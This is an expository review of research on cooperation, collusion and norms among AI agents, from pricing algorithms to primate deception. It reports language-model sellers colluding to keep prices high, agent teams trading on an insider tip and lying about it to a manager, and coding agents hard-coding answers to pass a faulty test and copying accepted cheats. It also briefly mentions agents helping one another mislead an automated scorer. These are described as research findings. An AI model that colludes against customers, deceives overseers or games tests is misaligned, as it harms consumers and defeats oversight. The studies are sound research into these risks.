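Bachrach's team trained small networks by independent learning on a larger version of this game. Five agents had weights of about 6 each, and a team needed a total weight of 15. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, they received their shares and the game ended. After 500,000 games, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values, although the strongest agents got somewhat less than predicted. A hand-written program that demanded a share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8% of the reward, while a trained agent in the same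 position earned 20.3%.

Independent learning worked here partly because the game enforced any proposal the agents accepted, so they did not have to trust one another. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) removed that guarantee. In its Gifting game, three players start with five chips each and take turns either giving one of their own chips to another player or throwing it away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins 1 point, and players who tie for first place share it. Two players who exchange chips can shut out the third and get 1/2 each. But whoever gives first risks getting nothing back, because an agent that receives a chip does better by keeping its advantage than by returning the favour.

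Three independent learners soon threw away all their chips and got 1/3 each. When the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied the moves of one of the other two, the copied learner started giving chips to the program, and the two shut out the third player. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner cooperated only once it had a partner that reciprocated.

Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts that bound both sides to particular moves. Two agents that could sign contracts reliably beat a third that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated, as the shifting offers in the 12-point game would suggest. Penalties for breaking a contract also produced alliances, but only after the program forced agents to propose some contracts at random during training. Otherwise, agents that were still moving at random would have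 broken most of their contracts and learned never to sign any.

The alliances in Gifting are collusion, but the excluded player can see who is giving chips to whom, and nobody has to lie to it.

### Sellers against their customers

Sellers that keep prices high form an alliance against their customers. The customers, in turn, tempt each seller to leave the alliance by buying more from whoever charges less. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates this temptation for four sellers whose products cost 1 per unit to supply:

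| Prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price, 1.33 | 0.08 each |
| All four charge the monopoly price, 2.05 | 0.20 each |
| One charges 1.50, the others 2.05 | 0.34 for the cheaper seller, 0.08 for each of the others |

The seller that undercuts gains 0.14 in the first round. If the others respond with competitive prices, it then loses 0.12 in each round of the price war. The threat of a two-round price war is enough to make undercutting unprofitable for a patient seller.

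Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to make such threats by trial and error. They paired Q-learners that chose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. Their measure of success was the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

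A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In a typical setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54. The two then gradually raised their prices again, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the seller that made it. Sellers without memory cannot punish a rival's price cut, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level. Sellers that gave little weight to future profits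 also gained little.

Calvano's sellers stored their estimates in tables, knew the recent history and explored for a very long time. Sandholm and Crites's Q-learners cooperated most in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the same conditions, which may explain why Calvano's result seems to conflict with the many experiments in which independent learners defect. The sellers also learned extremely slowly, typically taking hundreds of thousands of rounds.

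### How often do learning algorithms collude?

Economists disagree about how far these results generalise. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, which depends on rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which algorithms never learn that undercutting would be profitable. In its analysis, Q-learners can get stuck at high prices when they stop experimenting, which is spurious collusion.

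The same algorithm can collude with or without punishing defectors. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the forced price cut by copying a running market, changing one seller's price in the copy and comparing the two versions. Q-learners punished the cut, as Calvano had found. But in a simulated financial market, where traders profit by jointly holding back their orders, Q-learners got 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading without punishing anybody. A trader that stopped holding back would have made more money, but the Q-learners had stopped placing aggressive orders because random noise had made some of them look unprofitable.

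Genuine collusion can also be fragile. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) found that it vanished when algorithms moved from training to a test market, because their strategies were fitted to the rival they had trained with. For collusion to last, firms would therefore have to coordinate on how they design their algorithms.

Other algorithms often compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, moved towards competitive prices both in this market and in one with differentiated products.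 Yet *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that PPO sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. The outcome evidently depends heavily on the details of the market and the training.

It is also unclear which algorithms firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern is consistent with collusion, but margins alone cannot show what the software had learned.

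The cause of a high price matters more to regulators than to customers, who pay the same whether it comes from punishment or from a failure to learn. To break up an enforced cartel, regulators have to weaken the sellers' ability to detect and punish undercutting, while sellers that have misread their market may only need better information.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without the long training that Q-learners need. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or reveal that its rival was also an AI. Both agents saw recent prices and wrote notes for their next round.

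Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. A prompt that warned against undermining profitability led to profits close to a monopolist's. Another prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The researchers also went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's prices, so the aim of avoiding price wars can influence what agents charge. It probably explains only part of their pricing, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars.

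Fish and colleagues report similar results with the newer GPT-5.2, but Tran and Yu got more mixed results when they retested it. Its average price was above even the monopoly level, which drives customers away, and its profit gain was only 27%. Two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Still, when one GPT-5.2 seller cut its price, the other matched the cut almost exactly. None of the other eight language-model sellers that Tran and Yu tested without training punished price cuts. Several instead followed a fixed habit, which Tran and Yu revealed by changing the currency. If all prices and costs are ten times higher, a sensible seller multiplies its markup by ten, but these models did not adjust properly.

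Lee's market had four sellers, each run by one of four companies' cheapest models. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano had no gain because its prices drifted too high. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini sellers tended to have higher profits than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others followed. Although Gemini sustained the collusion, it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers in the same market. They charged a few cents less than Gemini, which responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

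The way a company sets up its agents also affects whether they collude. In Bichler's experiments, language models that chose a new price every round after seeing their rival's past prices could keep prices high. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing less often, moved towards competition. A theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggests one reason is that a seller with poor market data can't reliably tell when a rival has undercut it, so its threat to punish is not credible.

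Agents that can talk may not need to learn how to form coalitions. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers with a message channel agreed on a price of 15 in the first round and kept to it. They wrote about mutual benefit and the need to avoid price wars.

### What training teaches a seller

All these language models kept their original weights. Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that made Piche's models greedy. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10%. The table shows results from the first training run for each rival:

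| Training rival | Profit gain | Share of the price cut that the other copy matched |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | −169% | 0% |
| Copy of itself | 10% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96% | 0% |
| A cheater that undercuts | 96% | 100% |

The untrained model charged so much that it earned far less than a competitive seller. Training against itself taught it to add about half a unit of currency to its costs, whatever its rival did. The resulting price was close to the competitive price, so this training corrected the overpricing without teaching the model to collude.

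A model that trained against tit-for-tat learned that undercutting would bring prices down, so it kept its prices high. It never learned to punish, because its training partner never undercut it first. Two copies of this model earn nearly as much as a monopolist, but only because neither undercuts the other, and a seller that did would profit from it.

Training against a cheater taught the model to match price cuts. Copies of that model could enforce high prices in only four of nine training runs, and even then cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Harsher price wars would have stopped the cheater, but the model almost never tried them, so it could not learn their value. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the model learned to use them, though mostly in situations like those where they had occurred. The agents in Gifting had the same difficulty with contracts that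 carried penalties.

The two models with a 96% gain would look identical from their prices alone, but they would behave very differently if a new seller entered the market and undercut them. To predict how well a coalition will hold up, it is more useful to know what its members have learned to do to a defector than how well they cooperate with one another.

These sellers don't have to deceive anyone. Customers can see the price, even if they don't know why it is high. An alliance needs deception when an outsider who knew about it could stop it.

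### Teams that hide a misdeed

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams conceal misconduct more often than single agents. In a simulated investment firm, an agent receives a tip about a secret merger, which it would be illegal to trade on. The agent then has to explain its trading decision to a manager, who asks directly whether it knew about the merger.

In the single-agent version, one model did everything. In the team version, three copies of it had separate jobs. Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena made the trade and wrote the report. Seven open models took part, from the Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 families, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times. Another language model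 judged the results:

| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, if it had hidden the reason | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Onyame and colleagues conclude that coordination amplifies strategic deception. Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents overall, but almost entirely because they made the illegal trade more often. Once the trade had happened, a single agent was nearly as likely to lie about it as a team was. If teams had hidden their trades at the same rates as single agents, their overall deception rate would still have been 59.8%.

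The division of labour may explain why teams traded more. Maya's job included passing on private information, so the tip reached Elena in a colleague's briefing, along with Noah's recommendation. No single agent had to receive the tip, judge it and act on it. Elena may also have followed the example of colleagues who were willing to use the tip. Or the extra steps may have mattered more than having colleagues. A test in which one agent works through the same three stages alone would help to separate these explanations.

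The effect was strongest when the scenario threatened the organisation's survival. Teams then traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs, compared with 41.5% for single agents. Under this pressure, instructions to behave ethically restrained teams much less than they restrained single agents. The gap in sustained deception between teams and single agents was 71 percentage points with ethical instructions but only 19 with ruthless ones, partly because single agents given ruthless instructions deceived so often.

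The written exchanges included shared cover stories, which are better evidence of collusion than the rates alone. But only Elena reported to the manager, so a high team rate does not show that all three agents set out to deceive. The study also did not train the models as teams, so its results describe what existing models do when someone puts them together. There is a similar gap in the evidence on a real case, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In that attack, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate helped one another mislead an automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) did not investigate whether training to collaborate had contributed.

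Training individual models to be honest did carry over to teams. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general examples of admitting earlier dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of which involved insider trading. In a further stage, each model wrote its own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of a small, honest model from the same family. The table shows the share of all runs in which the deception lasted through the manager's question:

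| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After honesty fine-tuning | 16% | 30% |
| After both stages | 6% | 15% |

The first stage of training made teams much less likely to trade on the tip, but only slightly more likely to admit why when they did. The share of teams that traded on it fell from 68% to 37%, while the share of those teams that hid the reason fell from 91% to about 86%.

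The improvement was also weaker under severe pressure. When the organisation's survival was at stake, 28% of teams kept up the deception after both stages of training, down from the original 87%. The models lost little general ability. The largest drop was about 3 percentage points, on a test of school mathematics.

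## How agents learn, enforce and spread norms

A cartel whose members can gain by undercutting each other lasts only if they punish anyone who does. Larger groups often rely on norms, which are patterns of behaviour that members follow and expect of one another. Many norms depend on sanctions such as fines or open disapproval, and the agent that punishes is often a bystander with no direct stake. This creates a second dilemma, because punishing leaves the punisher worse off and every member would prefer somebody else to do it.

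### A pointless rule that helps

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to gather berries on a map. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly learn which one caused the drop. Berries are plentiful, so the agents do not compete for food.

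Any agent can fire a beam that takes 20 points from itself and 35 from its target. The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and an agent that hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third version added a "silly rule", an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

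The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The taboo also raised the group's total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. Adding the silly rule made the agents even better at avoiding the poison. It also increased the group's total reward, but only for a while in the middle of training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for the number of comparisons, this increase was statistically significant in two periods.

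Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. The agents first stop firing at unmarked agents, then get better at hitting marked ones, and only then start to avoid taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, but to obey a rule, agents must learn to recognise a particular berry. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes quicker and more reliable, which makes both taboos easier to learn.

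To check this, the team took agents out of training at various stages and put each in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents that had trained with the silly rule were quicker to fire at a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. As expected, among the 15 populations that trained with only the useful taboo, those that punished more at the start spent much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among populations that trained with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.39) and could be due to chance.

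In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the team also varied the task's difficulty. The silly rule tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act, though not with every increase. This makes sense if a pointless rule does more good than harm only where the useful rule is hard to learn.

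The experiment's designers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. The reward removes the hardest part of enforcement, the dilemma over who should punish. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, so an agent that obeys the rule sacrifices nothing for the group.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents learn the norms themselves. Every agent sees a public record of when one agent could have fired at another and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent gets a small extra reward for firing when the classifier predicts punishment and a penalty for firing when it doesn't. In most experiments, the penalty was twice the reward. Agents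 don't need to know each other's rewards or weights. The researchers suggest that self-driving cars from rival companies could learn local customs this way, from a shared record of when drivers honk at one another.

They tested the method on two games. In one, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster when it covers more of the field. Half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. The group does best by planting a single colour, but its members disagree about which, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, a version of river cleaning with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if the agents concentrate on removing one kind. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and turns grey after eating, so free riders are easy to spot.

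Agents with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour of berry or one kind of pollution, and they earned more on average. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the gain must have come from better-aimed punishment rather than less fighting.

Learned sanctions can hold a bad norm in place as firmly as a useful one, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early in training. If agents start out planting blue and punishing those who don't, the whole group can settle on blue, as happened in some runs. Every agent likes at least one of red and green more than blue, and never prefers blue to either.

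The researchers had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the gains soon faded. One possible reason is that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier gets no new examples of misbehaviour and becomes worse at identifying what to punish. The gains were smaller when agents learned only from sanctions they had witnessed themselves. As in the poison experiment, the designers supplied the motive to punish, this time by rewarding agents for agreeing with the group.

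Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers infer the rules by watching experienced agents, and the rules persist as agents join and leave. However, these agents comply with whatever rules they infer, so the experiment explains how agents learn a norm but not why a selfish agent would obey it.

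### Agreeing on a name

Some norms need no enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them, as with drivers who all keep to the same side of the road. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied such norms in groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five encounters but did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

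With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using the same letter. Three of the models took no more than 15 rounds, and populations of 200 also reached agreement. In a two-letter version with Llama 3.1 70B, agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it didn't match.

The groups favoured some letters even when single agents did not, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the preference. Given a choice between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, no different from chance. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters reversed, it chose Q in only 45%. As agents with such histories meet,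 the small imbalance grows until M becomes the group's norm.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rejected letter, to see how many were needed to overturn an established convention. Experiments with people suggest that it takes about 25% of the group. For the language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter even without pressure, so some of these conventions were already fragile.

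Critics have argued that these results look the same as data leakage, in which a model reproduces patterns from its training text, and that repeating a word that has worked is trivial for a model. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team answers that the collective bias and the tipping points go beyond repeating a successful word. That seems right, although the uneven reactions that produce these group-level effects may well come from the training text. The experiment also cannot show whether language models would keep a norm that requires a sacrifice, because an agent loses nothing by saying M instead of Q.

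### Governing a shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which agents do give something up by following a norm of restraint. Five copies of a language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good.

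If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month and each has caught 120 tons after a year. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake. If they take everything in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

The researchers also told the same story about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, and ran each of the three versions five times per model. The table shows the only models in the main comparison that ever kept the resource alive for all 12 months:

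| Model | Runs that lasted the year, out of 15 | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Eight other models never sustained the resource, and several of them exhausted it in the first month of every run. Exhausting the resource hurts even a purely selfish agent, so greed alone is a poor explanation. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents kept their communities alive longer (r = 0.83). Conversation, most of it negotiation, reduced overuse by 21%.

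The agents became significantly better at preserving the resource when given a prompt based on universalization, the principle of considering what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which includes a specific limit and a warning that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more. The improvement could therefore come from the moral thinking the prompt encourages or from giving the agents the result of the key calculation.

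To test how robust the agents' norms were, Piatti's team let four GPT-4o agents interact for three months, then added a newcomer that sought only its own profit. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less. The number of runs that lasted the year fell from eight to five out of 15, but that difference could be due to chance. Fairness declined more clearly, from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means that all agents end up with equal amounts.

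All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones should be much better at the arithmetic. That would remove one cause of collapse, but it may also make them better at working out when they can gain by defecting.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several institutions directly. The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own points.

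In single games with no institution, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, by contrast, several open models kept cooperating with changing partners. The instruction to maximise points may explain part of the difference.

The researchers then added one of four institutions:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
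- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose their move, and they know its plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them.

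In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both use it, and defects for a player who uses it alone. A player whose partner uses the mediator gets 2 by using it too, and at most 1 by staying out. If the partner stays out, using the mediator is the same as defecting, which always gives a higher payoff than cooperating, so a player never loses by using the mediator.

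A contract can work just as well. If it requires a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

The next table shows the average scores in the four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher scores became more common:

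| Institution | All six equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition between models thus made the population more selfish without an institution and more cooperative with one. The models usually justified their moves by their own payoffs, which suggests that they cooperated because the institutions made cooperation raise their payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every institution in the table can sustain cooperation among rational players, although the guarantee is somewhat weaker for the simpler version of reputation. The differences in cooperation between institutions therefore come from how the models played.

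Reputation did worst because the models used it badly. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. De Melo and colleagues found that models cooperated more with partners of good reputation, but in their experiment each model faced the same partner for 20 rounds. Some models also defected often in the first round, and when partners change, the damage can spread through the group.

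Mediation and contracts, the two most successful institutions, need enforcement from outside the game. A mediator has to stick to its published plan, and somebody has to collect the payments under a contract. Repetition needs no outside enforcer, but it requires agents to keep meeting the same partners. The weak result for reputation matters because large groups of strangers often have neither an outside enforcer nor repeated encounters.

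### Passing strategies to the next generation

Agents that rely on reputation may improve if successful strategies pass from one generation to the next. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with a donation game. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each. In every round they form random pairs, and one agent in each pair can give up some of its units. The other receives twice the amount given. No two agents meet twice, so an agent cannot repay a favour or a slight directly, but donors see how the recipient has treated others.

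After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, then the game starts again. The experiment runs for ten generations in all. The researchers compare replacing the poorer agents to users replacing an AI assistant that does worse than its rivals.

In theory, reputation can support giving. Suppose that with each donation the giver loses c and the recipient gains b, and that donors know a recipient's record with probability q. A policy of helping only those who have helped others can resist free riders if qb > c. In this game b is twice c, so donors need to know the record more than half the time.

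But when there are no free riders, agents that help everybody do just as well as agents that follow this simple policy. They can therefore become common, and free riders can then exploit them. A simple record also counts against an agent that refuses to help a free rider. More stable norms take the recipient's reputation into account, so such a refusal counts as justified.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations. Their strategies included increasingly elaborate ways of punishing free riders, and some also depended on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little sign of building on earlier strategies, while GPT-4o agents grew less trusting and cooperated less. When agents could spend resources to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two models' groups did not benefit. Results varied between runs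 of the same model, apparently depending on the strategies in the first generation.

Selection may not have caused these changes. Within a group, an agent that receives a lot and gives little ends up rich, so selection can favour stinginess unless others punish it. A model could become more generous over the generations just because it tends to make strategies kinder when it rewrites them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge their design cannot rule this out, so it adds a neutral condition to its own experiment, in which instructions are passed on without selection. Choosing the survivors at random in some runs of the donation game would have separated the two explanations.

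### Why simulated towns are weak evidence

Researchers have also let language models interact in open-ended worlds, though the results are easy to overrate. Vallinder and Hughes mention a virtual town where restaurants competed for customers and improved their products, and a "survival environment" where agents formed social contracts.

A town counts as a single observation, however many residents it has, because the residents influence one another. A custom that all of them share may have started with one agent's chance remark. This matters because outcomes can differ between groups of the same model, as they did in the donation game. Even with 15 runs per model, Piatti's team could not tell whether a greedy newcomer made collapse more likely.

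The design is often a bigger problem. A model trained on many stories about small towns can produce a believable town, with promises, gossip and elections, even if its agents have learned nothing from each other. To show that a norm arose from the agents' interactions, researchers would need to run many towns, change one rule at a time, and include towns where agents cannot see what the others do. The naming game and GovSim are much less lifelike, but they are simple enough for this kind of comparison.

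### How cheating spreads

Bad norms can spread the same way useful ones do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the wrong test pass anyway, for example by hard-coding the expected answer. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

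Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed teammates' submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nothing was hidden from these agents, so they copied the violation without being deceived.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions that left the sentence out.

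Agents seem to treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the example also shows agents a method that works, which may be why rejecting a cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

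Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if they came before the system had accepted the cheat. When the file had no accepted or rejected labels, a team chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. But once the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note placed in the file instead of the chat made almost no difference.

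Models responded very differently to seeing one accepted cheat in the file. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so Claude Opus 5.5's result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks.

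The models' weights were fixed, so the agents picked up the habit from text in their context, not through training. The habit could still carry over to new tasks. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even with an empty file, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Cheating might last longer if developers trained a model on the accepted work of such teams, but the study did not test this.

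Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In networks where they posted warnings, 12% of the other agents were cheating at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents without one.

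These figures all come from one programming problem. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, none of the 3,055 submissions broke the rule. The numbers of agents imply that eight networks worked on the first problem and four on the second. The study does not establish why agents cheated on only one problem. A cheat may have been harder to write for the second, or the agents may have found the faulty test easier to recognise and report.

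## Two accounts of how social intelligence evolved

The agents in Vaid's teams learned to cheat by copying one another. Biologists who study the origins of human intelligence usually treat exploiting others and learning from others as rival explanations for how it evolved. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis focuses on exploitation, while cooperative-culture accounts focus on learning, along with shared goals and childcare.

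### Why apes seem cleverer than they need to be

Apes reason impressively in laboratory tests but seem to have little use for this ability in the wild. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey watched gorillas for two months and saw them do little but eat, sleep and play. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn this by trial and error or imitation, not by reasoning. In *The social function of intellect* (1976), Humphrey proposed that the hard problems apes face come from other members of their group. Each animal benefits from keeping the group together, but also from exploiting and outmanoeuvring the others. Humphrey compared this to chess, where a player must plan several moves ahead against an opponent who is also planning.

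If cleverer animals have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last, and an ability that once gave an advantage becomes average. Humphrey called this a ratchet. It would stop when intelligence became a burden, most likely because social disputes took up too much time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon.

Humphrey's essay also contains much of the rival account. Humphrey suggested that complex societies arose partly because they worked as schools, in which the young had time to explore and older animals to imitate. Long childhoods and several generations living together then led to conflicts that required social skill. Humphrey also thought the chess comparison was incomplete, because a chess player only wants to win, whereas social animals partly adopt their partners' goals, a tendency Humphrey called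 sympathy.

### Deception among monkeys and apes

Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) described a zoo colony in which power depended on alliances. A male called Luit displaced the leader, Yeroen, who then helped a younger male, Nikkie, displace Luit. Yeroen could no longer lead, but he could still help decide who did, as in the game where any two of three agents can share the prize. After hurting his hand in a fight with Nikkie, Yeroen hobbled for nearly a week, but only when Nikkie could see him.

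A single researcher sees few such incidents and may hesitate to publish them, so for *Tactical deception in primates* (1988), Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists. They received 75 records and added published cases, including Yeroen's limp. They defined tactical deception as using a normal act in an unusual context, so that a familiar individual is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. Their edited book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, published the same year, gave the hypothesis its name.

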